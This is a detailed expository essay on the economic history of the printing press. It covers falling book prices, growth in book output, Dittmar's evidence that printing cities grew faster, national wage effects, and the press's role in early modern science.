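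Paper was fairly new in Europe. Mills were working in Palermo and Muslim Spain in the tenth century, at 20 places in Catalonia and Italy by 1300, and at another 25 in France during the following century. They reached Germany only between 1390 and 1450, just before Gutenberg began printing. Printing required paper, but Dittmar found no significant association between a city having a press by 1500 and being near a mill.

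### How far prices fell

The economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden estimates that the real price of Dutch books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous*, a paper on the living costs of rich and poor in England, Clark (2004) puts the fall in English book prices at 75 per cent between 1450 and 1530. Dittmar relied on these figures in 2011. For the 2019 draft, he collected his own from more than 1,600 sales of printed books between 1460 and 1625.

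About half of the prices come from a single buyer. Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus, bought books of every kind across Europe and recorded what he paid for each. He noted, for example, that one book cost 8 negmit in Antwerp on 29 July 1531, when a gold ducat was worth 320. His notes cover more than 800 purchases in 41 cities from 1512 to 1539. The other prices come from a Venetian bookseller's records for 1484, an Italian collector's purchases from 1560 to 1618, and a German historian's list of 491 sales.

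Comparing average prices over time would be misleading, because the books changed too. A folio, whose sheets are folded once, is much larger than an octavo, whose sheets are folded three times. Dittmar therefore used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price, to separate changes in the books from changes in the price of a comparable book. He estimated the yearly trend in price per page, measured in days of a labourer's wages, with and without allowing for format, illustrations, coloured ink, binding, parchment and 37 categories of subject.

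Without the adjustments, the price per page fell 2.4 per cent a year. With them, it fell 1.7 or 1.8 per cent, so changes in the books account for a little under a third of the decline. Nearly all of that share comes from physical features, and subject made almost no difference. Dittmar also writes that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's by the mid-1500s. The table converts each claim into a yearly rate, counting a year's wages as 250 days' pay, as he does.

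| What the estimate covers | Period | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch books | 1450–1500 | 67% | 2.2% |
| English books | 1450–1530 | 75% | 1.7% |
| European printed books, per page, like for like | 1460–1600 | 91% | 1.7% |
| European printed books, per page, unadjusted | 1460–1600 | 97% | 2.4% |
| A whole book, from a year's wages to a day's | 1460–1550 | over 99% | about 6% |

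The first four rows conflict less than their totals suggest. Prices that fall 1.7 per cent a year drop 58 per cent in fifty years and 75 per cent in eighty. At 2.4 per cent a year, they drop 70 per cent in fifty years. The Dutch figure lies between the two fifty-year results, and the English one matches the eighty-year result. The adjusted and unadjusted series show larger total falls mainly because they cover more years.

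The last row measures something different from the others. A chart in the same draft puts 200 pages at close to 100 days' wages in the 1460s and under one day's by 1600. At the earlier price, a year's wages bought a book of about 500 pages. If the price then fell at a steady rate, 200 pages still cost five or six days' wages in 1550, and a book that cost less than a day's pay had fewer than forty pages. The claim in the introduction seems to compare a long book with a pamphlet. The chart also shows a steeper fall than the regression, whose 2.4 per cent a year would make prices about thirty times lower by 1600 rather than a hundred. This is probably because a trend fitted to all the sales gives little weight to the few expensive books at the start.

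The adjusted rate is the better measure of how productive printers became, but the unadjusted rate may better reflect the cost of access. A student benefits when a text once available only as a large folio can be bought as a small, plain octavo. Both rates probably understate the gain over manuscripts, since printed books were much easier to read.

### Did the fall stop?

The sources disagree about how prices moved after 1530. In Clark's series, English prices stay until the late 1700s at about a third of their level before Gutenberg. Van Zanden estimates that Dutch prices fell from a third of their old level to a sixth between 1500 and 1800, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Dittmar tested for a change in trend in the middle or later part of the sixteenth century and found none. By his like-for-like estimate, the price per page fell another 70 per cent between 1530 and 1600, when Clark's series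 shows English prices as flat.

The English series compares book prices with the living costs of a fairly prosperous household, while Dittmar compares them with labourers' wages. This difference doesn't explain the gap. In England, at least, those wages bought less and less during the sixteenth century, which would make book prices seem to fall less when measured in wages than in goods.

The quality of the data probably explains more. Clark used appraisals of dead people's estates, which would include old books as well as new ones. He did not adjust for the kind of book, and he had only 32 prices from before 1450. Van Zanden inferred Dutch prices from the cost of inputs such as paper, with an assumption about how those inputs combine, so his series could miss printers getting better at using them. Dittmar used prices that buyers actually paid, so his evidence for the later sixteenth century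 is the strongest of the three. His evidence for the 1460s is much thinner and often omits the city of sale. His data also end in the early 1600s, so they don't show whether prices levelled off after that.

Readers far from a press paid more than these averages suggest. In contracts of the late 1500s between printers in Lyon and Poitiers, 360 kilometres apart, transport added 20 per cent to the price. Shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost 30 days of a skilled craftsman's wages. Printers therefore often reprinted a popular text locally, which meant paying to set the type again.

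### Was output already rising?

*Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. For manuscripts, Buringh and Van Zanden took a sample of those that survive and corrected it for poorly represented regions and periods. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied the count by a guess at the average print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. They did not adjust for books that have vanished completely, and they regard their totals as conservative.

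Our World in Data quotes an estimate that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. By that estimate, fourteenth-century scribes produced fewer than 30,000 books a year on average, so output in 1550 was more than a hundred times higher. The British Library's catalogue of books printed before 1501 lists 27,873 editions. At 100 to 500 copies each, that is between 3 and 14 million books in the first half-century of printing, probably nearer the upper figure because later editions were larger.

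But output was growing long before the press. Over the whole thirteen centuries it grew by about 1 per cent a year. AI Impacts fitted one exponential trend to the century totals before 1500 and another to those after, and found that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. This means output went from nearly doubling each century to growing about fivefold.

Buringh and Van Zanden also measured jumps in book output by how many years ahead of the previous trend each new total was. Output was 180 years ahead in 1500 and 138 years ahead in 1550. But it had also been 161 years ahead in 900 and 134 in 1200, when scribes had no new machine. They find that monasteries mattered most for book production in the early period, and universities and lay readers later. The numbers of monasteries and universities and the size of the urban population together explain almost 60 per cent of the variation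 in medieval output per person.

The earlier jumps show that demand alone could raise output quickly from a low level, but not that the growth after 1450 would have happened without printing. If output had kept doubling every 104 years from the fourteenth-century average, it would have reached at most 115,000 books a year by 1550, about a twenty-fifth of the estimate. AI Impacts calls the manuscript figures "extremely non-robust", and the printed figures scale with the assumed size of editions, but both would have to be badly wrong to close a gap of that size. The spacing of the data is a greater problem for judging how sudden the change was, because with one total every fifty or a hundred years, a jump within a decade looks the same as steady growth over several decades.

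The evidence for a break in the price trend is weaker. English book prices also seem to have dropped around 1350, which the economist Timothy Irwin attributes to the spread of paper-making. AI Impacts concludes that the press clearly broke with the trend since 1350, but that over a longer period it may have continued a decline that began with paper. There are too few English prices from before 1450 to be confident either way.

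### The same press for three centuries

Dittmar describes printing technology as largely unchanged between 1500 and 1800, yet output kept growing at the new, faster rate. Larger editions can't have lowered costs much more by then, since going from 500 copies to 1,000 in the example above saves less than 2 per cent. Even if prices fell until the early 1600s, as Dittmar estimates, something else must have kept output growing for the next two centuries.

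Buringh and Van Zanden attribute the growth in book production to higher literacy as well as lower prices. When books were expensive, people who could not afford them gained little from learning to read. As books got cheaper, more people found it worth learning, and they then bought books. The press made this possible, but the pace depended on how quickly families and towns taught their children to read. We cannot tell from the numbers how much of the growth came from this effect and how much from rising population and income, which would have increased demand for books anyway.

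### What people printed

A large share of early printing was religious, and 72 per cent of the editions printed before 1501 were in Latin, which most Europeans could not read. In the early 1470s Italian printers produced so many classical and literary texts that by 1472 they had more than they could sell. They had already paid for type and paper, so they had a strong reason to try other subjects. Over the following centuries theology's share of printing declined and fiction's grew.

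Books on science, medicine and technical subjects were almost absent in the 1450s and still only 3 per cent of titles in the late 1500s, though more and more of them were in everyday languages. Merchants had more to choose from, as printers published hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and commercial law between 1480 and 1550. Presses also printed large numbers of pamphlets, price lists and notices for local use. Historians call this "city printing", and because so little of it travelled or survived, no one has a good count.

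## Did cities with printing presses grow faster?

Dittmar's 2011 article on the press is the main reason economists take printing seriously as a cause of growth. Dittmar compared the growth of European cities that had a press by 1500 with that of similar cities that had none, over the next three centuries. The printing cities grew faster in the sixteenth century. Estimates of how much faster, and of how much of the difference was due to printing, depend on several debatable choices.

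### The cities and their populations

The British Library's catalogue of early printing lists editions from 196 cities, and two histories of printing add nine more, for a total of 205. Italy had 56 of them, Germany 40, France 39 and England 3. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities had no press in 1500, and neither did important ports such as Marseille, Bordeaux and Dublin. This makes it possible to compare large cities that had presses with large cities that didn't.

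The population figures come from a compilation by the economic historian Paul Bairoch and two colleagues. They looked for every European city that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some point between 1000 and 1800, and found about 2,200. Where they could find them, they collected population estimates for each city once a century until 1700 and every fifty years after that. Dittmar could use 495 of the cities to study growth between 1500 and 1600, and 135 of those had early presses.

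Income would be a better measure of growth than population, but no income data exist for individual cities. Wage records survive for only about 20 cities, and just eight of those series reach back to the early 1400s. All eight cities got a press, so they can't be compared with cities that didn't. Population is a reasonable substitute because more people died in early modern cities than were born there. A city could grow only by attracting migrants, and most migrants came for work and better pay. The main exceptions were political capitals, which grew because rulers brought their courts and officials with them.

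### The size of the advantage

Dittmar's regressions controlled for a city's initial size, its country, and how well institutions in its region protected property from rulers. They also controlled for whether the city had a university, was a capital, stood on a Roman site, or lay on a navigable river or the Atlantic, Mediterranean or Baltic coast, and for the number of editions it had printed per inhabitant. The table gives the extra growth of printing cities after these adjustments. The standard error measures how far chance could have shifted an estimate, and economists usually take an estimate seriously when it is at least twice its standard error.

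| Period | Extra growth of printing cities, in log points | Standard error | Cities | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 291 | 0.07% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 495 | 0.19% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 515 | 0.13% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 622 | 0.10% |

An advantage of 0.19 log points means that a printing city was about 21 per cent larger in 1600 than it would have been without a press. By the same estimates, a press added about as much to a city's growth in that century as a navigable river (0.18), but less than an Atlantic port (0.34) or capital status (0.95).

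Cities with presses gained most of their advantage between 1500 and 1600, when it grew by 0.19. It grew by another 0.07 in the following century and by 0.04 in the one after that. The samples differ slightly, so these increases are approximate, but they look more like a one-time increase in city size spread over about a century than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

Dittmar's summary of the article says that printing cities "grew 60% faster". This refers to their rate of growth, and does not mean that they became 60 per cent larger than other cities. The average city grew slowly, by 0.27 log points over the century, or about 0.27 per cent a year. The extra 0.19 log points for printing cities is roughly 70 per cent of that average, and the article does not show how the figure of 60 per cent was calculated.

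Dittmar also estimates that printing accounted for 18 per cent of all city growth between 1500 and 1600. The 135 cities with presses, 27 per cent of the 495 in the sample, gained 0.19 log points each from printing. Averaged over all the cities, this is 0.19 × 135/495, or about 0.052 log points, which is 19 per cent of the average growth of 0.27 log points. The small difference from Dittmar's 18 per cent is probably due to rounding. The calculation counts each city equally, whatever its size, and assumes that presses in some cities did not slow the growth of others.

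### Were these cities growing faster already?

If printers had chosen promising cities, those cities should have been growing faster before 1500. Dittmar reports that they had no earlier advantage, but his figures don't rule one out. His estimate of their advantage from 1400 to 1500 is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.08, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.09 and 0.23, a range that includes the later estimate of 0.19. The rise from 0.07 to 0.19 is only slightly larger than the uncertainty around it.

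A difference-in-differences comparison gives clearer support. Population estimates exist for every century from 1300 to 1800 for 202 cities, 83 of which had early presses, so Dittmar could compare each city with its own past. Relative to their growth in the fourteenth century, the printing cities outgrew the others by 0.09 log points in the fifteenth century, 0.34 in the sixteenth, 0.13 in the seventeenth and 0.19 in the eighteenth. Only the sixteenth-century figure is statistically significant. The fourteenth century is an awkward baseline because the Black Death struck mid-century, but the jump after 1500 is large.

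Historians of printing also doubt that printers were good at choosing cities that would grow. Printers needed a backer with money and a town with steady demand, and many moved from town to town until they found both. Others came because a bishop or a pair of professors invited them. Guilds and governments hardly restricted where they could settle.

### The advantage without adjustments

Weighted by population but otherwise unadjusted, printing cities grew 0.20 log points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600, close to the adjusted figure. Between 1500 and 1800, they grew only 0.07 log points more, compared with 0.30 after adjustment.

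The raw and adjusted results differ because printing cities were larger. They had about 23,500 inhabitants on average in 1500, compared with about 7,200 in other cities. In Dittmar's regressions larger cities grew more slowly, and a city twice the size of another was predicted to grow 0.21 log points less by 1600 and 0.44 less by 1800. Printing cities therefore grew quickly for their size, even though by 1800 they had grown little more than the average town. The adjusted result for 1800 depends heavily on estimating the relationship between size and growth correctly.

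The unadjusted advantage also varied widely by country. Over the sixteenth century it was 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, which together had 61 of the 135 printing cities. In the Netherlands, printing cities grew more slowly than the rest, partly because of war. The largest gaps were in England and Austria (0.95 each) and Denmark (0.88), which together had four printing cities, including London, Vienna and Copenhagen. But Dittmar's adjusted results do not depend on any one region. Leaving out Germany raises the estimate for the 202 cities from 0.34 to 0.39, and leaving out Italy and the Netherlands raises it to 0.41.

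### Ports and inland cities

Most of the effect came from 16 ports that had an early press, out of 45 ports among the 202 cities. In the sixteenth century these 16 grew by 1.39 log points more than other ports, which is a factor of four. Inland cities with a press grew by only 0.10 log points more than those without, with a standard error of 0.15. Averaged over the 83 printing cities, the two estimates come to 0.35, almost exactly the overall figure, and the 16 ports account for more than three-quarters of it.

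Dittmar attributes this to the merchants' manuals. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic*, dates from 1478, and Luca Pacioli published the first description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Some manuals included tables for interest, tariffs and transport costs. Better arithmetic was more useful to a merchant in a port, where moving goods was cheap, than in an inland town.

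The explanation is appealing, but a fourfold difference is a large effect to attribute to textbooks. Cheap shipping should also have made it easier to bring books to ports that had no press, even if damp damaged some of them. Several ports grew very fast in the sixteenth century because of the new ocean trade, and in a group of 16 a few such cases could dominate the average. Dittmar has partial answers. He allows separately for growth on the Atlantic coast, and his results don't change when he leaves out the English cities, including London. Ports were also less likely than other cities to have a press by 1500 (36 per cent against 43 per cent), so printers don't seem to have chased maritime trade.

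### Distance from Mainz

Printers may have chosen cities that were already likely to grow, so Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether it had a press. He compared 410 cities, again controlling for size, ports, rivers, institutions and other characteristics, and also for latitude and longitude.

Doubling a city's distance from Mainz made it about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500 and lowered its growth over the next century by about 2 log points. If distance affected growth only through presses, a press raised growth by 2 divided by 0.04, or about 50 log points. With unrounded figures Dittmar gets 58, which he converts to 78 percentage points of extra growth. (His summary of an earlier draft on the website VoxEU gave 60 points.) On this estimate, printing accounts for 68 per cent of city growth in the sixteenth century.

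That is three times the estimate from the ordinary regressions, although the instrument was meant to remove an upward bias. Dittmar suggests that the presence of a press is a crude measure of how much a city used print, and that cities near Mainz may have developed a richer print culture. He also considers whether these cities had more to gain from printing, as northern Italy might have had compared with the south, but the estimate without Italy is still 67 log points. The standard error of the main estimate is 29 log points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to more than a doubling, including the 19 log points of the ordinary regressions.

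Small errors can also change the method's estimate a lot. If being twice as far from Mainz reduced a city's growth by just 1 log point per century for reasons unconnected with printing, half of the estimated effect would disappear. Such a reason is easy to imagine, since Mainz lies on the Rhine, one of Europe's main trade routes, and distance from Mainz also measures distance from the middle of the continent.

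Dittmar tested his instrument, distance from Mainz, by checking whether it was related to city growth before printing spread. He found no statistically significant relation between 1400 and 1500. But the estimate for that century is −0.05, larger in magnitude than the −0.03 he found for the century after 1500, and it is not significant because its standard error is four times as large. An earlier version of the article compared cities within the same country and found that more distant cities grew faster before 1500, though this result was not significant either. The fifteenth-century evidence is too noisy to show that the instrument is valid.

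Later evidence is mixed. After 1517, distance from Mainz no longer made German-speaking cities less likely to get their first press. This fits the idea that distance had mattered because the method of casting type was a trade secret, since an Italian author published instructions for it in 1540. But cities closer to Mainz still grew faster in the seventeenth century, and Dittmar estimates that the relation was as strong as it had been before printing. The early presses may still have been helping these cities grow, or the region around Mainz may have had some lasting advantage.

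Dittmar also repeated the analysis with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant effect. The estimate using Paris is −14.25 log units, which is implausible. Figures like this appear when a variable hardly predicts which cities got a press, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The exercise confirms that printing spread from Mainz, but it doesn't show that being near Mainz helped cities through printing alone.

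### Migrants, guesses and neighbours

Some of the extra growth may only have been migration from other towns. In Spain, printing cities grew by 0.37 log points over the sixteenth century while the other towns shrank by 0.15. Migration between towns would produce this pattern, though other causes could too. In Dittmar's account, presses helped a city in good part by attracting paper mills, translators, booksellers and students, and many of these would presumably otherwise have gone elsewhere. He assumes that presses did not hold back other cities and refers to evidence for this in an online appendix. If most migrants came from villages, he could well be right.

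The population figures are a more basic problem. Guinnane's criticism of the usual historical data concerns whole countries, and many of the city figures are based on censuses and tax records. But many others are educated guesses that could be off by 30 per cent or more. Even random errors in a sample of 495 cities can create a false advantage for printing. Suppose Bairoch and his colleagues put a city at 10,000 people in 1500 when it really had 14,000. If their estimate for 1600 is right, the city will seem to have grown faster than it did. Because printers responded to its real size, it was also more likely to have a press than other cities recorded at 10,000, so adjusting for recorded size doesn't remove the false advantage.

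The same errors would also have raised the estimate for 1400 to 1500, which may partly explain why it is above zero. The change in the estimate between the two centuries is therefore safer evidence than the 0.19 alone.

Nearby cities also resemble each other. They share weather, wars, rulers and trade routes, so 410 cities do not provide 410 independent pieces of evidence. If one region booms, any variable that depends on location, including distance from Mainz, can seem to explain it. The economic historian Morgan Kelly has argued that many studies of this type overstate their statistical significance for this reason. Dittmar allows for resemblance between cities in the same country, but this correction is unreliable with only about fifteen countries, and it ignores neighbours on opposite sides of a border, such as Strasbourg and Basel. The instrument and the comparisons between countries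 are most vulnerable to this problem. The comparison of each city with its own past is less vulnerable, although regional booms could affect it too.

### Newer studies of the same cities

A convincing replication would need new population figures, and there don't seem to be any. A later dataset that also covers cities outside Europe takes its European populations from Bairoch and his colleagues, according to its *Data Appendix*. Economists have started using the number of authors linked to a city in library catalogues as a yearly measure of its growth, but this measure can't settle the question for printing, because having a press makes a town's authors more likely to appear in a catalogue.

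Researchers have made more progress in measuring what cities printed. For *Knowledge and Growth*, Queiró (2018) collected records of 5.5 million books published in ten countries between 1450 and 1800 from a worldwide network of library catalogues. Italy is missing because its national libraries do not belong to the network. He estimated how many books per inhabitant each city had recently published, giving less weight to older ones, and tested whether a city grew faster after periods when it had published more. Because this compares each city with itself, permanent advantages such as a good harbour can't explain a positive result.

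Queiró found that a city at the 75th percentile of book output, among cities that printed anything, grew about 17 log points more per century than a city that printed nothing. Dittmar used a different method and got a similar figure, 19. Queiró's relation holds in France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, but not in England, where London produced 93 per cent of books. When he allows each city its own long-term trend, the estimate falls from 8.4 to 5.6 log points per unit of his logarithmic measure of book output.

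Queiró uses the same population figures as Dittmar, so his study is not an independent check. Cities whose recorded size is too small are a problem for his study too, because they would tend to have many books for their size and then seem to grow.

His results by subject are harder to explain as an error in the data. Librarians had recorded a subject for 12 per cent of the books. Books on technology and on business and finance were most strongly related to later growth, followed by medicine and history. Books on religion and literature, the bulk of early printing, were not reliably related to it. If errors in the population figures or a city's general prosperity were producing the result, religious and literary books would probably predict growth too.

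One result conflicts with Dittmar's explanation. When Queiró separated business books from finance books, only finance books predicted growth, and he had counted commercial arithmetic and accounting as business. But his data run to 1800. In a later study of books published between 1450 and 1600, Dittmar found that business books in particular were associated with city growth, so manuals may have mattered most when they were new.

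Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, also looked for a natural experiment, using yearly data on more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities to identify printers who died prematurely and left the firm to a widow or heir. A printer's early death has little to do with his city's prospects, so it can show what happens when the local printing trade changes for non-economic reasons. Later work along these lines reports that competition between printers predicted how ideas spread and how cities fared economically. This design is stronger than relying on distance from Mainz, but it measures the effect of more competition in cities that already had printers, not the effect of a city's first press.

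### The effect on whole economies

Gregory Clark argued in a 2001 working paper that the effect of printing on the whole economy was "unmeasurably small". According to Dittmar, his reasons were that the book trade was tiny and that buyers responded only modestly to lower prices. Growth accounting strongly supports this argument. Suppose people spent 0.1 per cent of their income on books, and printers' productivity rose by 1.7 per cent a year from 1450 to 1600, matching Dittmar's later estimate of how fast the like-for-like price of a page fell. The economy would gain 0.1 per cent of 1.7 per cent, or 0.0017 per cent, each year. After 150 years, people would be about a quarter of 1 per cent better off, far too little to show up in national figures.

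The claim about buyers looks doubtful. If Western Europe produced a hundred times as many books in 1550 as in a typical year of the fourteenth century, and each cost a quarter as much, spending on books rose about twenty-five-fold. But even if books took 1 per cent of income over the whole period, buyers' gain from cheaper books would be under 3 per cent of income. Only spillovers, which Clark's argument leaves out, could have made the gain much larger.

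Mokyr agrees that the total effect was small, although he regards printing as one of history's most important reductions in the cost of accessing knowledge. *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* (Mokyr 2020) gives the scribes who lost their work to the press as an example of technological change before 1750, and argues that innovation in that period was too weak to make "much of a dent" in the low growth rates.

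Dittmar's city estimates are more compatible with Clark and Mokyr than they seem. The 135 printing cities had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500. If a press made each city grow by an extra 0.19 log points, together they had roughly 700,000 extra inhabitants by 1600. If all of these people would otherwise have lived in villages, each produced 50 per cent more in the city, and Europe had 80 million people, printing would have raised Europe's total output by about 0.4 per cent. With the much larger estimate from the Mainz instrument, the increase would be a little over 1 per cent. Printing could therefore have made dozens of cities grow much faster without a noticeable effect on national figures for that century. The calculation ignores any benefit that spread beyond the printing cities or arrived after 1600.

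Baten and van Zanden (2008), in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth*, found that countries that published more books per inhabitant had better wage growth in the following half-century. They counted new titles and editions in eight Western European countries for every half-century from 1450 to 1800, and allowed for each country's initial wage level, its overseas trade, the protection of merchants from rulers, plague, and the Thirty Years' War in Germany. Literacy, usually estimated from how many people could sign their names, was not associated with better wage growth.

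Real wages fell in most of these countries as populations recovered from the Black Death, so doing "better" often meant a smaller fall. Britain and the Low Countries kept wages near their high fifteenth-century level, but Italy and Spain did not. Baten and van Zanden attribute much of this divergence to skills, which they measure by book production.

The evidence is thin, with only 54 observations. In the main regression, a result this strong would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if books made no difference, just above the usual limit of 5. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The article describes wage growth as a change in logarithms, but the values range from −1.66 to 1.73, which would mean wages falling by four-fifths or rising more than fivefold in fifty years. They are probably changes in the wage index itself, which averages about 5. A country one standard deviation ahead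 in book production would then have gained an extra 0.2 or so on that index, or 4 per cent, over half a century. The article's text gives 0.29, based on a coefficient of 0.33, but its results table lists the coefficient as 0.22.

Rich countries also buy more books, so the link between books and wages could partly reflect wealth. To reduce this problem, Baten and van Zanden relate wage growth to books published in the previous half-century. When they also use religious diversity and compulsory schooling laws as instruments, the estimated effect rises from 0.22 to 0.37 and becomes statistically significant. But religious division also brought war and refugees, so it is hard to believe that it affected wages only through books. In a separate test on 15 countries, including the United States and several in Asia, those that published more books per head in the late eighteenth century had faster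 income growth between 1820 and 1870, after adjusting for income in 1700.

These results are better evidence about reading than about the press, since all eight European countries had at least one press by 1500. Spain had presses in 24 cities by then, eight times as many as England, but by the late eighteenth century Spain published fewer titles per inhabitant than any of the other seven countries.

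## Did printing speed up science?

Clark's argument that the book trade was too small to matter leaves out spillovers, and science is the most likely place to find them. An astronomer may spend thirty years on a theory that a reader can then learn for the price of a book. In 1543, about ninety years after Gutenberg began printing, two of the most famous books in the history of science appeared within a few months of each other. A Nuremberg printer published Nicolaus Copernicus's theory that the earth travels round the sun, and a Basel printer published Andreas Vesalius's illustrated anatomy of the human body. Historians disagree about whether the press helped these men make their discoveries or only helped them find readers.

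### What a press could do for a scholar

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic case for the press in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that having many identical copies of a book let scholars do things they could not do with a few copies that all differed.

A scribe who copies a table of planetary positions makes mistakes, and the next scribe copies them and adds more. If each scribe gets one number in a hundred wrong, nearly ten in a hundred are wrong after ten copies, each made from the last. A printer may be no more careful, but all 500 copies of his edition have nearly the same mistakes on the same pages, so a reader who finds one can tell the others where it is, and the printer can issue a list of corrections. Pictures gained even more from printing, because copyists usually spoiled them faster than words. *Locating disease spread*, an article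 on medical images, dates the modern history of scientific illustration to the printed books of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Vesalius could refer a reader in another city to a letter printed beside a particular muscle, because the reader's woodcut had the letter in the same place.

Cheap copies also let one person compare many sources. Copernicus spent most of his working life in a small cathedral town on the Baltic, far from the main universities. He could still consult printed astronomical tables and a printed edition of Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer whose system he replaced. Eisenstein argued that Copernicus could survey a wider range of records than any astronomer before him, and so could more easily see where they conflicted.

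Corrections could then accumulate from one edition to the next. Universities taught the anatomy of the Greek physician Galen, who had dissected animals and wrongly attributed some of their features to people. Vesalius helped to revise a printed edition of Galen in 1541, and two years later his own book listed Galen's errors. He published a revised edition of that book in 1555, and younger anatomists corrected him in turn.

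Finally, a printed book gave a discoverer a public claim to have been first. Galileo saw moons beside Jupiter in January 1610 and had a book about them on sale by March, in time for the Frankfurt book fair. Dittmar quotes a letter in which Galileo told the Grand Duke of Tuscany's secretary that he had hurried because he was afraid somebody else would make the same discovery and publish it first. He planned to add further observations in a reprint. Galileo named the moons after the Grand Duke's family, the Medici, and within months he left his professorship at Padua to become their court mathematician.

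None of this strictly required a press. Galileo protected his claim to his next two discoveries, about Saturn and Venus, by sending colleagues anagrams in letters and revealing the solutions later. The astronomer Ibn al-Shatir, who died in 1375, worked from manuscripts, and his planetary models were mathematically equivalent to those of Copernicus, according to *Quantifying the scientific revolution* (de Courson, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2023). Printing may still have made such work more common and harder to lose.

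### Could readers trust a printed book?

The historian Adrian Johns argued that printing did not by itself make texts fixed and reliable. *The Nature of the Book* (1998), his study centred on seventeenth-century London, describes how printers pirated, abridged and altered each other's books, and how readers could not assume that a book was what its title page claimed. Printers often corrected errors partway through a print run, so even copies of the same edition differed. According to Johns, it took generations for people to make print trustworthy, through guilds, licences, learned societies and authors who supervised the work.

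The famous cases give him some support. Andreas Osiander, the clergyman who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's book, added an unsigned preface that presented the moving earth as only a convenient device for calculation, and many readers took this for Copernicus's own opinion. A Frankfurt printer pirated Galileo's book the year it came out, with crude woodcuts in place of the engravings. In 1496, a witness told the Venetian authorities that printers were stealing proofs of new books from their rivals' workmen and publishing their own versions first.

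Eisenstein replied in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. She had not claimed that early printers were accurate. She objected mainly that Johns had left out the comparison with manuscripts, which was the point of her book. Even a bad edition gave hundreds of readers the same text, and they could then complain about it.

Researchers have checked how far texts converged by studying one textbook, *The Sphere*, an introduction to astronomy that Johannes de Sacrobosco wrote in the thirteenth century and universities still used in the seventeenth. *Evolution and Transformation of Scientific Knowledge over the Sphaera Corpus* (2020) traces which pieces of text publishers reprinted from one edition to the next. Beginning in the 1530s, and for at least thirty years, material spread across Europe through editions from Wittenberg. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human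 capabilities* (2023) concludes that by the end of the sixteenth century, students all over Europe were learning the same astronomy from these books. The printed editions typically had 40 to 50 illustrations, while medieval manuscripts rarely had more than five.

Texts did converge, as Eisenstein's argument predicts. But it took about a century, and it happened because publishers imitated a few successful editions, which is closer to Johns's view. Half a century after Copernicus, universities were using printed books to teach a more uniform version of the earth-centred astronomy he had tried to replace.

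### What universities paid for science

Piracy also meant that most authors earned little from their books, since printers in other cities could copy them freely. But it made them better known, and well-known scholars were valuable to universities competing for students and to rulers who wanted advisers and prestige. Dittmar therefore looks for the effect of printing in professors' pay, in the same 2019 draft that supplied the book prices.

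He collected payroll records from 1400 to 1599 for the universities of Bologna, Florence, Padua, Pavia, Perugia, Pisa and Rome. Each entry gives one professor's salary for one year, which he compares with a year's pay for a skilled building craftsman. His main chart uses 8,357 entries and his regressions use 7,015. The last column of the table compares science professors' pay with that of their colleagues at the same university in the same quarter-century, and shows how much wider the gap was than in 1450–74.

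| Quarter-century beginning | Professor at the 25th percentile (years of craftsman's pay) | Median professor (years of craftsman's pay) | Average professor (years of craftsman's pay) | Change in the science premium since 1450–74 (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 |
| 1425 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.87 | 0.09 |
| 1450 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.93 | – |
| 1475 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 2.87 | 0.27 |
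| 1500 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 3.46 | 0.28 |
| 1525 | 0.92 | 2.07 | 3.66 | 0.23 |
| 1550 | 0.93 | 1.76 | 3.21 | 0.20 |
| 1575 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 3.42 | 0.26 |

The median professor earned about as much as a craftsman until printing reached Italy, and about twice as much from the 1520s on. Badly paid professors gained too, and most professors never published a book, so the gains did not go only to famous authors.

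Pay rose more for science professors than for others. Dittmar counts astronomy, mathematics, natural philosophy, botany, anatomy and medicine as science, and law, theology, poetry, rhetoric and classical languages as other subjects. After 1475 the pay premium for science was about 0.27 log points (31 per cent) higher than before, and it stayed near that level for the next hundred years. This looks like a one-time rise in the price of scientific skill, but when he allows separate trends for the faculties of arts, law and medicine, the premium keeps growing, reaching 0.41 log points by the end of the sixteenth century. Whether the premium had stopped rising by 1500 is therefore unclear.

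Universities also taught more science. In the records of 29,016 lecture courses, the share on scientific subjects fell slightly before printing and rose from the late 1400s. Student numbers grew roughly in line with town populations. When price and quantity rise together, the usual cause is higher demand, so these figures suggest that demand for scientific teaching had increased.

Professors' salaries seem to have risen after they published, particularly in science. An Italian professor's salary was on average 0.67 log points higher, or nearly double, after he published another scientific or mathematical work. At German universities the difference was 0.22 log points. The difference for publications in law or medicine was much smaller or too uncertain to interpret. A professor whose reputation was growing would probably have published more and earned more anyway, and Dittmar cautions against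 reading these estimates as causal. Few professors published while their salaries were on record, and names in the Italian payrolls are often too vague to match with books.

Since no systematic records of Italian graduates survive, he turned to Germany and followed 21,586 people who took degrees at 17 universities between 1386 and 1550. The share who became mathematicians, astronomers or doctors began to rise after printing started and before the Reformation. It never went much above 1 per cent, however, so the trend rests on a couple of hundred people, and the later careers of about two-thirds of the graduates are unknown.

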